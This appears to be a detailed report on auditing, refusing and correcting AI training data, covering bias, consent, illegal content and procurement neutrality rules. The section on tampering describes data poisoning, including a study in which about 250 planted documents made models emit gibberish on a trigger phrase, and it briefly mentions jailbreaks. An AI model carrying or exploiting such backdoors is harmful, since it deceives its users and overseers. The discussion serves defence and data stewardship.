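That exception makes the order milder than its title suggests. A vendor can meet the requirement to be transparent about ideological judgements by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations. The order also applies only to what the government buys.

Its main weakness is that it singles out one ideology and defines it very broadly. One of its examples is plainly a failure of accuracy, in which an image generator changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and America's Founding Fathers. But its definition of DEI includes "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. People dispute those concepts, and a model that had never learned them could not explain the dispute.

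The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued guidance in December 2025. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) repeats the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask every vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model, system or data, resources for users, and a way to report output that violates the principles. They may also ask for more, including:

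- training activities that affect factual accuracy
- the results of bias tests, such as pairs of prompts on political topics
- changes that the developer made to comply with another government's rules.

An agency can end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The guidance expires after two years unless OMB decides otherwise.

A developer could satisfy all this without revealing much about its data. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that the guidance doesn't ask for data sources, relies on vendors' own tests and requires changes to existing contracts only where "practicable". She also objects that complaints usually go to the vendor, which has an obvious conflict of interest. The guidance is slightly better on this last point than she suggests, because agencies must also have a process for their own staff to report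 violations.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, went further in a draft contract clause. According to the law-firm blog Alston Privacy, the draft prohibited contractors from intentionally embedding ideological judgements through training data, and let the government test models on undisclosed benchmarks. Secret tests stop vendors from training a model to pass them, but also make bad results hard to challenge. EPIC, a US privacy organisation, and its partners warned that "ideological neutrality" was undefined, so an administration could use the clause to push developers towards its own politics. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the draft.

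According to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026), the final clause took effect on 19 October and includes some changes that industry groups had requested. Later that month, the Pentagon issued its own guidance on applying the two principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

These rules could conflict with anti-discrimination law. Suppose a developer adds text about female managers so that a recruitment tool stops favouring men. In the EU, this could help an employer avoid indirect discrimination. In the United States, an official might see the change as "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", which the order lists as part of DEI. The think tank Brookings asks what freedom from such "dogmas" means in practice, since it surely can't mean that algorithms have to favour discrimination. The developer could probably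 still sell the tool to an agency by disclosing the change, but a cautious company might prefer to leave the data unchanged.

### The censorship objection

Ball and Hackemann's argument applies to governments and companies of every political leaning. They point out that alignment methods work for any purpose, so the techniques that stop a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing a massacre. Of the methods they compare, filtering pretraining data takes the most computing power but has the deepest effect, because a model can't reproduce information it never learned unless someone supplies it later.

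The main evidence comes from China, where developers filter out "problematic" material and compile lists of forbidden keywords. The internet regulator reportedly makes them prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions that a model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The People's Daily, the party's newspaper, has developed a "mainstream values corpus" for training. State censorship also affects some Western models, which give censored answers when a user writes in simplified Chinese because the Chinese text they were trained on had already been censored. This is a defect of both accuracy and representation, even if no one at those companies intended it.

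Ball and Hackemann recognise that all alignment suppresses something, so they need a way to identify misuse. They consider alignment misused if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see nor challenge the decision.

Ball and Hackemann discuss two opposing replies, the first from some libertarians who would stop alignment research altogether. These libertarians argue that adults can decide what to read and that nobody expects Microsoft to check every Word document for harmful content. They see jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions, as a kind of insurance for people living under censorship. Ball and Hackemann disagree because models without safeguards also hurt people, and they mention suicides linked to chatbots.

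Everyone notices when a model is banned, but users may never find out what a filter removed. A censor's ability to ban models is therefore a weak reason to think the danger is exaggerated, as some do. They also point to the courts in democracies, which offer more protection, but unevenly. The US constitution would probably prevent the government from ordering censorship, but it may protect a company that slants its own model.

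Ball and Hackemann show that censors use these methods, but they don't show how much alignment research has helped censors. Keyword lists are much older than chatbots. Their evidence is a stronger argument against secret filtering than against filtering in general. It supports publishing what a filter removes and why, and keeping a range of competing models available, which they also recommend.

### Five tests for a decision

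None of these sources provides a complete test for whether to treat a pattern as a defect. The following list combines elements from several of them.

| Test | What the developer should be able to show | Where the element comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A stated reason | Which criterion the pattern fails, and what the developer assumes about the data | Friedler and colleagues, who call for explicit assumptions |
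| A plausible path to harm | The steps from the pattern to an injury or loss | Chouldechova, who traces error rates to longer sentences |
| The mildest adequate remedy | Why a smaller change would not be enough | The EU proportionality test, as Wachter and colleagues describe it |
| Equal treatment of comparable views | That the same rule applies when the politics are reversed | The neutrality principle in the US order, and the paired prompts that OMB suggests |
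| A way to contest the decision | Who can see it, and who outside the team hears objections | Ball and Hackemann on recourse, and Hickok on complaints |

Chouldechova's calculation is a good model for tracing how bias leads to harm. She considers a rule that gives defendants rated high-risk the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who don't reoffend, the average difference in sentence between two groups is the gap between the maximum and minimum penalties multiplied by the gap in false-positive rates. If the penalties are 12 months and none, and the false-positive rates are 0.20 and 0.05, non-reoffenders in the first group spend an average of 1.8 months longer in prison than those in the second. Few decisions about training data allow such an exact figure, but the developer should at least be able to name the steps that lead from the biased pattern to the harm.

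Equal treatment is the hardest test to apply because people will disagree about which views are comparable. A reasonable starting point is to compare moral views with other moral views that carry similar risks, and factual claims with others that have similar evidence. A developer who keeps annotators' objections to alcohol but deletes objections to meat would then need to explain why. The Olmo 3 developers, who filtered out "Chinese political values" but no other country's, would also need to explain their choice. A developer would not need to explain keeping a moral objection to vaccines while rejecting a false claim about their side effects.

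Two developers could pass all five tests and still reach opposite decisions, because they may start from different criteria. But the tests rule out some decisions in the three cases. Deleting every post with the slur fails the mildest-remedy test if people who know the group can separate greetings from attacks. Discarding the view on meat as noise fails because there is no path to harm. The business news can stay in a general corpus, but a recruitment tool needs some correction. Illegal data, and data that people never agreed to share, are a separate matter, because there may be grounds to refuse them even if they contain no bias.

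## When to refuse data

A reviewer can refuse a single item, everything from one source, or an entire dataset. The reviewer should first check whether there are legal grounds for refusal, because these leave the least room for judgement and because someone who opens an image collection to look for bias may already be handling illegal pictures.

| Ground, in order | Evidence needed | What to refuse |
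|---|---|---|
| 1. Illegal content | A match with an expert body's list, or that body's confirmation | The item, and the whole dataset until someone has scanned it |
| 2. Missing rights or consent | Licences, terms of use and opt-out signals, with dates | The item if only its owner objects, the source if its terms forbid the use, the dataset if it came from a pirate library |
| 3. Tampering or unknown origin | Mismatched hashes, gaps in the lineage, web addresses that changed hands | The source, because planted items are hard to recognise |
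| 4. Hazardous knowledge | Experts' judgement that the text would help someone cause mass harm | The item |
| 5. Bias beyond repair | A reason why relabelling, reweighting or adding data would fail | The label or category, or the dataset if nobody can inspect it |

The scope should widen only when nobody can separate the bad items from the rest.

### Illegal content

LAION-5B was a public list of 5.8 billion captioned links to images, which the non-profit LAION compiled for training image generators. In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that the list linked to many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. According to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, Thiel's team at Stanford mainly compared fingerprints of the images with databases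 that child-protection organisations maintain, so the researchers did not have to look at the images. Some of these fingerprints are ordinary hashes. Others, called perceptual hashes, stay nearly the same when someone resizes a picture.

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023 and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, eight months later. British and Canadian child-protection organisations supplied about 16 million hashes, and 2,236 of the dataset's links matched hashes from them or from Thiel (LAION, 2024). LAION calls this an upper limit, since many of the links were probably dead. The limit applies only to images those organisations already knew about, because hash matching can't detect others.

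LAION therefore also removed any link that combined suspicious keywords with a score above 0.95 from a classifier for unsafe images. This removed 65 million links, about 1.1% of the dataset. Anyone with an old copy can clean it by deleting the links that are missing from the new version. If LAION had removed only 2,236 links, those missing links would have been a directory of abuse images. The larger removal also makes the links to abuse images very hard to find, because they are mixed in with 65 million others.

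LAION also complained that it learned of the findings from a journalist a day before publication, although the researchers had known of the problem for weeks or more. A reviewer who finds illegal material should tell the authorities and the dataset's maintainer before anyone else.

Datasets should be scanned for abusive material whatever their purpose. Researchers use NudeNet, a collection of over 700,000 images, to build tools that detect nudity. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports that nearly 680 of these images are known or suspected by the centre to be abusive material involving minors. The dataset had been available since June 2019, and more than 250 academic works had cited it, used it or used a classifier trained on it.

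Scanning can also produce many false alarms. In 2025, Amazon flagged 1,098,047 items in public web data, removed them before training and reported them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects such reports in the United States. Amazon (2026) later told a US senator that 99.60% were false positives and 4,376 were real. The mistakes hardly matter for training, since Amazon had scanned billions of items, but they matter a great deal to the people who have to investigate the reports. Before the correction, child safety officials also objected that Amazon had not told them where the material came from, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026). Amazon has since supplied web addresses where it has them. A developer can reasonably exclude an image on weak evidence, but should keep its web address and have a trained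 person check most matches before reporting them.

### Signals of consent

The oldest way for a website to refuse crawlers is robots.txt, a text file that names crawlers and the parts of the site each should avoid. It was designed for search engines, so it covers who may visit a page but not what they may do with the text afterwards. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) describes compliance as largely optional, while *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) notes that robots.txt is legally enforceable in Germany, with exceptions for scientific research.

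Newer signals are more specific. In 2025, Cloudflare, which delivers a large share of the web's traffic, introduced a line for robots.txt that lets websites set separate permissions for search, use in AI answers and AI training. The company Spawning offers artists a way to opt out. But crawlers can ignore any of these signals, and developers have not agreed on which ones to respect.

*Consent in Crisis* (2024), an audit by the Data Provenance Initiative, tracked some 14,000 web domains that supply three large text corpora. In a single year, robots.txt restrictions grew to fully block at least 5% of the text in C4, and at least 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4. Robots.txt files and terms of service often conflicted, so a crawler that obeyed one could still violate the other.

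Lee and colleagues examined images, for which the signals are even more scattered. They studied CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion image links with captions that anyone can download to train a model. In a sample of about 4.8 million English-captioned images, they searched for copyright notices in three places:

| Place | Images with a notice |
|---|---|
| Caption | 10,585 |
| Text visible in the image | 4,307 |
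| Metadata stored in the image file | 108,951 |
| At least one of the three | 123,096 |

The first three figures add up to 123,843, which is 747 more than the last, so at most 747 images, or 0.6%, had a notice in more than one place. A developer who searched only the captions would have missed over 90% of the notices. If the same rate holds across the full dataset, about 122 million images have a notice.

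Other signals were harder to use. Between 9% and 13% of CommonPool's images probably have a watermark, but the detectors that Lee and colleagues tried performed poorly on web images, often because they mistook ordinary text for a watermark. Of the images from the 50 largest web domains, 60% came from domains whose terms prohibit scraping. Many of these domains only store images for other websites, though. CommonPool records each image's address but not the address of the page where it appeared, so nobody can check that page's terms.

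Site owners try to single out AI crawlers in their robots.txt files. Of the images on sites whose file mentioned OpenAI's crawler, 93.1% were on sites that barred it entirely. Of the images on sites whose file had a rule for all crawlers, 3.9% were on sites that barred them all entirely. The standard tool for downloading CommonPool doesn't identify itself as an AI crawler, so it gets past nearly all of these refusals. Many sites also barred Common Crawl, whose archive supplied CommonPool's links. Lee and colleagues suspect that the owners did so after Common Crawl had visited.

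Because the signals overlap so little, a developer should treat any one of them as a refusal and check again when downloading. This still leaves out people who have never heard of robots.txt or don't control the site that hosts their work, so Lee and colleagues prefer an opt-in system for owners. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, found that 90% of respondents from the public and 64% of AI practitioners opposed training on copyrighted work without explicit consent. They had only 288 respondents, mostly European and partly recruited through social media, so the gap between the groups is more informative than the exact percentages.

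### What courts have decided

Courts have been more lenient than these respondents. In June 2025, two federal judges in the United States ruled that Anthropic's and Meta's training on copyrighted books was fair use. Lee and colleagues note that the dispute over pirated copies continued after these rulings. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle its case.

EU law lets anyone mine works they can lawfully access unless the owner has opted out. For online material, the opt-out must be machine-readable. Research organisations may mine works even if the owner has opted out. In 2024, a Hamburg court applied this research exception in LAION's favour. In November 2025, a Munich court found that OpenAI had infringed copyright in song lyrics that its models had memorised.

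In the same month, the UK's High Court ruled that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because the model doesn't store them. The court did not decide whether the training was lawful, because Getty had dropped that claim. These are all first-instance decisions, which higher courts can overturn. For a reviewer, they make the source of a copy at least as important as its use. If a dataset comes from a pirate library, as Books3 does, that is a reason to refuse all of it, whatever its licence label.

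### Tampering and unknown origin

An attacker can also plant material in training data to change how a model behaves, which is known as "poisoning". A Chinese standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), distinguishes two kinds. The attacker may add a large amount of wrongly labelled data to make the model worse in general, or a smaller set of data with a particular feature, so that the model goes wrong only when that feature appears.

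The smaller kind is more worrying because it may need very little data. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase. The number hardly changed between models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger ones trained on far more clean text. Gibberish is harmless, and the result doesn't show that a more dangerous behaviour would survive later safety training. But it undermines the assumption that a large corpus dilutes whatever an attacker puts into it.

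Reading samples won't find so few documents. If 250 of a corpus's billion documents are planted, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 0.25% chance of including even one. A reviewer does better to check who could have edited each source, when its content last changed, and whether its files still match their recorded hashes. Datasets of links need particular care, because an attacker who buys an expired web address can put a new picture there. LAION computed hashes of its images in early 2023 to guard against this, and the same hashes later let it find the abuse images without opening a link.

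An unknown origin is weaker evidence of a problem with a dataset than a failed hash check. Many public datasets lack good records, and refusing all of them would leave little to use. A missing record matters most when anyone could have edited the source, or when the data are meant to teach the model to refuse dangerous requests.

### Hazardous knowledge and bias beyond repair

Some text is legal, freely given and authentic, but would help someone make a weapon capable of mass killing. Refusing it should require an expert's judgement that it adds to what a reader could easily find elsewhere, and some reason to think that leaving it out makes the model less dangerous. Experiments with filtered corpora can test whether it does. Refusal should normally apply to individual items rather than whole sources, because a journal that has one dangerous protocol also has thousands of useful papers on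 medicine.

Bias is the last reason to refuse data because it can usually be corrected. But the image collection ImageNet had a problem that relabelling could not solve. It took its categories from WordNet, a dictionary-like database of English created in the 1980s, and 2,832 of them described people. Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairer Datasets*, had 12 graduate students mark every category that was offensive, or that could offend if someone applied it wrongly, such as a religion or sexual orientation. They marked 1,593 categories, which contained 600,040 images. Of the other 1,239, only 158 described something a picture can show. Relabelling cannot fix a category such as "philanthropist", because a photograph doesn't show whether someone is one.

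Yang and colleagues planned to remove the 1,593 categories and recommended training only on the 158. This would have little effect on most research, which used a subset of 1,000 ImageNet categories that included only three kinds of people: scuba divers, bridegrooms and baseball players. Twelve students from one department are a narrow group to judge offensiveness, though, and the researchers planned to let users of the website report further categories.

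Tiny Images, a dataset of 79.3 million pictures, also took its labels from WordNet. Its creators withdrew all of it in 2020, after an audit by Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane found slurs among the labels. Nearly 2,000 images were labelled with a racist slur, according to VentureBeat. In a statement that The Next Web (2020) reproduced, the creators said that people often can't recognise what is in pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels, so even checking every one by hand wouldn't guarantee that all the offensive images were removed.

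*Automating Ambiguity* (2022), which includes the audit, had recommended removing only the offensive categories, as ImageNet's maintainers planned to do. That would have removed the offensive labels but left the pornographic pictures, taken without consent, that the audit also found. If nobody can tell which items are bad, removing the whole dataset is the only reliable option.

*Multimodal datasets* (2021) argues against withdrawing datasets, which it calls "the path of least resistance". It found pornography and racist stereotypes in LAION-400M, LAION-5B's smaller predecessor, but recommended keeping the dataset available under a stricter licence because researchers can't inspect the private datasets that companies use. This is a good argument for keeping offensive material available, but not child abuse images, which nobody should circulate for study. Re-LAION-5B is a reasonable compromise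 because its users have to state their affiliation and agree to use it for research.

### China's 5% rule

Most of these decisions depend on judgement, but China sets a numerical threshold. Its national standard for the safety of generative AI services, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It requires developers to sample each source, which can be a web domain, a supplier or an open dataset, both before and after collecting from it. If more than 5% of the sampled content is "illegal and unhealthy", they must refuse the entire source. They must then filter the data from the remaining sources item by item.

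The standard on training data, which took effect the same day, repeats the threshold and adds a check of the finished data. An assessor reads at least 4,000 items, and 96% of them must be free of the listed risks. An automated check covers at least a tenth of the data, and 98% of that sample must be free of them. Both standards are formally recommendations, but the one for AI services is also meant to support the government's registration and testing of chatbots.

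A numerical rule is easy to check and applies equally to every supplier. It also stops a developer from excusing a bad source because its data raise benchmark scores. But small samples are unreliable. If a reviewer reads 100 pages from a site where 4% are unlawful, the reviewer has a 21% chance of finding six or more and wrongly refusing the site. If 8% are unlawful, the reviewer has an 18% chance of finding five or fewer and wrongly accepting it.

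The rule also applies the same 5% limit to every kind of content. The acceptable share of child abuse images is zero, but the 2,236 suspect links made up 0.00004% of LAION-5B, less than 1/100,000 of the limit, so these links alone would not have led a developer to reject the dataset. Only the item-by-item filter could have caught them. For insults, 5% may be too strict, since a developer could lose 94 good pages to avoid six rude ones that a filter might have removed.

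The largest problem is what counts as unlawful or unhealthy. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated a draft of the training-data standard as *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, and warns that the draft's idea of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule and unflattering content about China. A newspaper that often published such articles could exceed the 5% limit, and all its other reporting would then be refused too. CSET also doubts, in its translation of the standard for AI services, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), that China can enforce the stricter measures, given how fiercely its AI companies compete.

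Rules based on judgement can account for severity and a source's value, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether an exception was carefully considered or just convenient. The EU's requirement that data for high-risk systems be "sufficiently representative" has this weakness. A developer could combine judgement with numerical limits by setting a limit for each kind of content and reviewing any source that exceeds one. The decision log would then show whether these reviews ever led to a refusal.

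### What refusal costs

When site owners refuse to let their text be used for training, they change whose writing remains in the data. News organisations and other well-maintained sites have the most reason to opt out, while the owner of a content farm has almost none. Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan found a machine-generated content farm that made up 12.3% of the words in FineWeb2's Slovak text. If the owners of half the other text withdrew it, the farm's share would rise to about 22%.

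Licensing can replace some of the lost data, but it favours people who have text to sell and someone to negotiate for them. A large publisher can license its whole archive, while the members of a forum where people write in African American Language usually can't license theirs. A developer that relies on licensed text will therefore have little of their writing.

Strict rules about sources can have a similar effect. The State Administration for Market Regulation's training-data standard also requires each source to supply at least 1% of the data of its type, such as text in one language. Read literally, this limits a developer to 100 sources for all its English text, which would exclude almost every small website. The standard's assessment method applies the 1% minimum to each "kind" of source, which is much less strict.

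A group's representation ratio can also be low because the group chose not to take part, and a developer who scraped its writing anyway for the sake of balance would be overriding that choice. It is better to calculate the ratios before and after each round of refusals, then ask the groups whose ratios fell on what terms, if any, they would take part.

### When the problem appears after training

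Deleting a file does not remove its influence from a model already trained on it. Pistilli and Trevelin argue that people therefore can't really withdraw consent after training, even where the law gives them that right. The dependable remedy is to retrain the model from scratch without the data, but for a large model this is so expensive that a developer will rarely do it for one person. More often, the developer will leave the data out of the next model and keep the current one in use.

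Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of training data without the expense of retraining the whole model. One approach splits the data into parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers. With 20 parts, removing a document means retraining only one of the 20 models. This removes the document's influence, but each model learns from less data, so the method suits small classifiers better than chatbots. For a large language model, developers usually train the finished model a little further so that it stops producing the unwanted content. Researchers have repeatedly recovered supposedly forgotten material with a small amount of new training, which suggests that this method often hides knowledge without erasing it. The developer also has to know what to remove. If a dataset contains 250 poisoned documents, someone who has found one may not have found the other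 249.

Regulators sometimes order a company to delete the model itself. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum delete face-recognition models built from users' pictures without proper consent. It imposed a similar order on the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023. The European Data Protection Board advised in December 2024 that authorities could order a developer to erase a model trained on unlawfully processed personal data. Such an order works best while the company holds the only copy. When LAION released its cleaned dataset, Thiel called for the withdrawal of "tainted models" that could still produce abuse images, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway took down an older version of Stable Diffusion that week, eight months after the original findings, but could not recall copies people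 had already downloaded.

Datasets are just as hard to recall. In 2019, the creators of MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, two collections of pictures of people, withdrew them after criticism of how they had collected and used the images. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan sampled 20% of the papers that cited these datasets or their derivatives, and counted 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC in 2020 alone. Most researchers had used derivatives, such as cropped versions with a different name. MS-Celeb-1M was also still on two download sites, and 20 repositories offered models trained on it.

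The creators had done little to discourage this. Microsoft replaced the page for MS-Celeb-1M with filler text and told a journalist that "the research challenge is over". A researcher who came across a copy had no way of knowing that anything was wrong with it. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) recommends that download sites require a standard report when someone withdraws a dataset, with the reasons and instructions for people who have copies, and keep that report permanently at the dataset's old address. Use may also decline with time. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four GitHub projects that used MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with 21 in the earlier study. But its authors searched by the dataset's name, which would miss many derivatives. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets*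 (2025) warns that such "zombie datasets" can also survive inside other datasets, where only a lineage record would reveal them.

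## How to correct data that are kept

Much of the data a developer keeps will still have bias that needs correcting. The right correction depends on where the fault is. For example, reweighting the data can't fix a wrong label, and relabeling can't add a missing group. The table lists six corrections, roughly from least to most intrusive.

| Correction | When it suits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
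| Context or source tags | The text is accurate about one time, place or viewpoint | The model ignores the tag |
| More data | A group is missing or rare | The new data come from the same narrow source, or repeat the same bad labels |
| Reweighting or resampling | A group is present but too small | A few people end up speaking for many |
| Relabelling | The examples are sound but the labels are wrong | The new annotators repeat the old mistake |
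| Counterfactual augmentation | A group is linked to a role or trait by accident | The edited copies are false or unnatural |
| Synthetic data | Examples are rare and easy to check | The writing model adds its own stereotypes |

A developer should normally start with the mildest correction that addresses the fault, partly because mild corrections are easier to undo. A developer who has lowered an example's weight can later set it back to 1, but an overwritten label is lost unless someone kept the original.

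### Context and more data

A source tag is a short note at the start of a document, such as "business news, 1998". It would suit business news from a job market where employers turned down qualified women, because a model could then learn that the shortage of women managers belongs to that period and not to management in general. The tag helps less if users don't indicate which period they mean.

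There is evidence that models can use context, though this evidence comes from prompts, not training data. In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) had nine older open models answer 160 questions from the World Values Survey as people from 59 countries. They compared the answers with the real ones and measured how much accuracy varied between countries by dividing its standard deviation by its mean. In a second test, the prompt also included how the same kind of people had answered three related questions. Most models became more accurate, and for nearly all of them accuracy varied less between countries. For GLM-4-9B, the most accurate model in the first test, the variation fell from 0.0486 to 0.0255. But the choice of context mattered, since much of the benefit disappeared when Qwen2.5-7B expanded the question in its own words before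 the search for related ones.

Data added to represent a missing group have to come from that group. Jian and colleagues also tested versions of Llama 2 that other developers had trained further on one of six languages. Average accuracy rose for the speakers of all six. Among Arabic speakers, however, it rose by 3.4% for Morocco and 0.9% for Egypt, and fell by about 1.2% for Jordan. A developer who wants to represent Jordanians therefore needs a target for text from Jordan, not just for text in Arabic.

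### Weighting people to match a population

In the three-country example, if the developer keeps all 7,000 judgements from country A, matching the users' shares would take 3,250 more from country B and 4,250 more from country C. Weighting the existing judgements is much cheaper. Each judgement's weight is its country's share of users divided by its country's share of judgements, which is 1 divided by the representation ratio.

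| Country | Judgements | Weight | Weighted judgements | Weighted judgements for X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7,000 | 0.4 / 0.7 = 0.571 | 4,000 | 2,800 |
| B | 2,000 | 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5 | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| C | 1,000 | 0.3 / 0.1 = 3 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 10,000 | 4,900 |

Support for X falls from 61% to 49%, so the pooled verdict changes from X to Y. To train with these weights, the developer multiplies each judgement's contribution to the training error by its weight. The reward model then fits the weighted judgements best when it scores X about 0.04 below Y, instead of 0.45 above it.

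Unequal weights also make the result less certain, because more of it depends on fewer judgements. The effective sample size shows how much information remains:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw² = 10,000² / 15,786 ≈ 6,335.

The weighted data are about as informative as 6,335 judgements with equal weights. The margin of error on the 49% is therefore about ±1.2 percentage points, so the true figure could be above 50%. This calculation assumes that the judgements are independent. If each annotator made 20 judgements, with the correlation of 0.2 assumed earlier for country C, the effective sample would shrink to about 1,320 and the margin would grow to ±2.7 points. The developer should conclude that users are evenly divided, not that they prefer Y.

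The calculation assumes that the user shares are right and that each country's annotators judge as its users would. The second assumption is doubtful for country C, where 44 of the 50 annotators live in the capital. If only a fifth of the country's people live there, its true support for X is about 48%, as calculated earlier. Overall support for X would then be between 57% and 58%, and the verdict would change back. Weighting by country made this problem worse because it tripled the influence of people in the capital.

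The developer could add weights for living outside the capital, but each of the 120 judgements from those six annotators would then need a weight of 20. Six people's judgements would make up 24% of the weighted total, and the effective sample size would drop to about 1,800 even before allowing for repeated judgements by the same person.

Weighting can't supply views that nobody sampled. If country C had no annotators, its weight would be 0.3 divided by zero, which is undefined. The developer could use country B's annotators to represent country C, but this assumes that people in the two countries think alike, and in this example it would put support for X at 58% instead of 49%. Weighting also can't recover a preference that annotators had no chance to express, such as a wish for a religious reply when every available reply was secular.

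Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested whether this kind of weighting improves a trained model. They used real annotations of 3,000 tweets to simulate a population in which half the people were quicker to call a tweet offensive. They then trained a small classifier on a pool with twice as many less sensitive annotators as more sensitive ones. Its probabilities matched the population's views less well than those of a classifier trained on a representative pool, and the error grew as the difference between the two types increased. Duplicating every annotation from the more sensitive annotators reduced the error to about the level of a representative pool.

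The classifier's score on yes-or-no decisions hardly changed in any of these conditions, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed both the problem and the improvement. Weighting did not help with hate speech, a rarer label, except on tweets the annotators disagreed about.

Weighting looked better in the simulation than it would with real people, because the type of annotator was the simulation's only cause of systematic disagreement. Eckman and colleagues point out that weights reduce bias only if the trait they are based on is related to the answers. Weighting by race, for instance, would have done little to correct Sap and colleagues' ratings of racist posts.

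### Weighting labels to close a gap

Another kind of weighting changes how often each group has a given label. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, give every example the weight

w(g, y) = P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y),

where P(g) is the group's share of the data, P(y) is the label's share, and P(g, y) is the share of examples with both. The top of the fraction is the share one would expect if group and label were unrelated. Suppose managers rated 40 of 60 applicants from group A as suitable, and 10 of 40 from group B.

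| Group and label | Applicants | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, suitable | 40 | 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 0.75 | 30 |
| A, unsuitable | 20 | 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.2 = 1.5 | 30 |
| B, suitable | 10 | 0.4 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 2 | 20 |
| B, unsuitable | 30 | 0.4 × 0.5 / 0.3 = 0.67 | 20 |

Half of each group now counts as suitable, while the size of each group and the overall share of suitable applicants stay the same. The effective sample size falls from 100 to about 83.

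This calculation assumes that the two groups should have equal rates, which needs its own justification. It also doesn't correct individual mistakes. If the managers wrongly rejected ten capable people from group B, the model still learns that those ten were unsuitable, only with less emphasis. It learns most from the ten the managers accepted, and if the managers were prejudiced, those ten may have been unusually strong applicants.

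The formula is wrong for opinions. In the three-country example, it would set support for X at 61% in every country, including country C, where 80% of judgements favoured Y. For preference data, developers usually want population weights, which keep each country's opinions and change how much each country counts.

Kamiran and Calders tested their methods on US census data by predicting who earned more than $50,000. A decision tree, a simple kind of classifier, predicted a high income more often for men than for women, with a gap of 16.48 percentage points. Deleting the column for sex left a gap of 16.65 points, because other columns can reveal a person's sex. Resampling, which duplicates some examples and drops others until the counts match those that weights would produce, worked better. A version that chose borderline cases to duplicate or drop reduced the gap to 3.32 points, while accuracy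 fell from 86.05% to 84.3%. Reweighting gave a somewhat worse trade-off between accuracy and the gap.

### Relabelling

If annotators marked friendly greetings as hostile, the developer should have people who know the group label them again without seeing the old labels. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), a study of image labels, notes that annotators tend to confirm whatever label someone proposes. To reduce this, the study mixed objects of all classes together and proposed no label. The task took much longer, but comparing the answers given with and without a proposed label showed how much the proposals had influenced people.

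Kamiran and Calders also have an automatic method, which they call "massaging". It changes the same number of labels in each group, in opposite directions, until the rates are equal. The number of changes in each group is the gap in rates multiplied by the two group sizes and divided by the total. For the 100 applicants, that is

(0.667 − 0.25) × 60 × 40 / 100 = 10.

Ten rejected applicants from group B become "suitable" and ten accepted applicants from group A become "unsuitable". A ranking model selects borderline cases, which keeps the loss of accuracy small. But that model learned from the same ratings, so its selections give little reason to think that the managers misjudged these 20 people in particular. The new labels may be useful for training, but they are not evidence of anyone's suitability, and the developer should store them separately from the originals.

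### Edited copies and synthetic text

Counterfactual augmentation adds a copy of each example with one detail changed. If a dataset has 9,000 sentences about male surgeons and 1,000 about female ones, adding a gender-swapped copy of every sentence produces 10,000 about each gender. This works best for short, invented text, such as "The surgeon washed his hands." It works poorly for business news, because a swapped report would give a real company a manager who never existed. The copies also keep every other detail of the originals, so most of the sentences about female surgeons would still contain details that people wrote about men.

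Synthetic data are useful for tasks where someone can check the result, but risky as a replacement for people. In the real survey, over 95% of Iraqis and about 60% of Americans said they trust their family completely. When Jian and colleagues simulated the answers with GLM-4-9B, both figures were around 40%. On more than half of the questions, the simulated Iraqi answers were closer to those of real Americans than to those of real Iraqis. A developer who used such answers to fill a gap in the data would be labelling American opinions as Iraqi.

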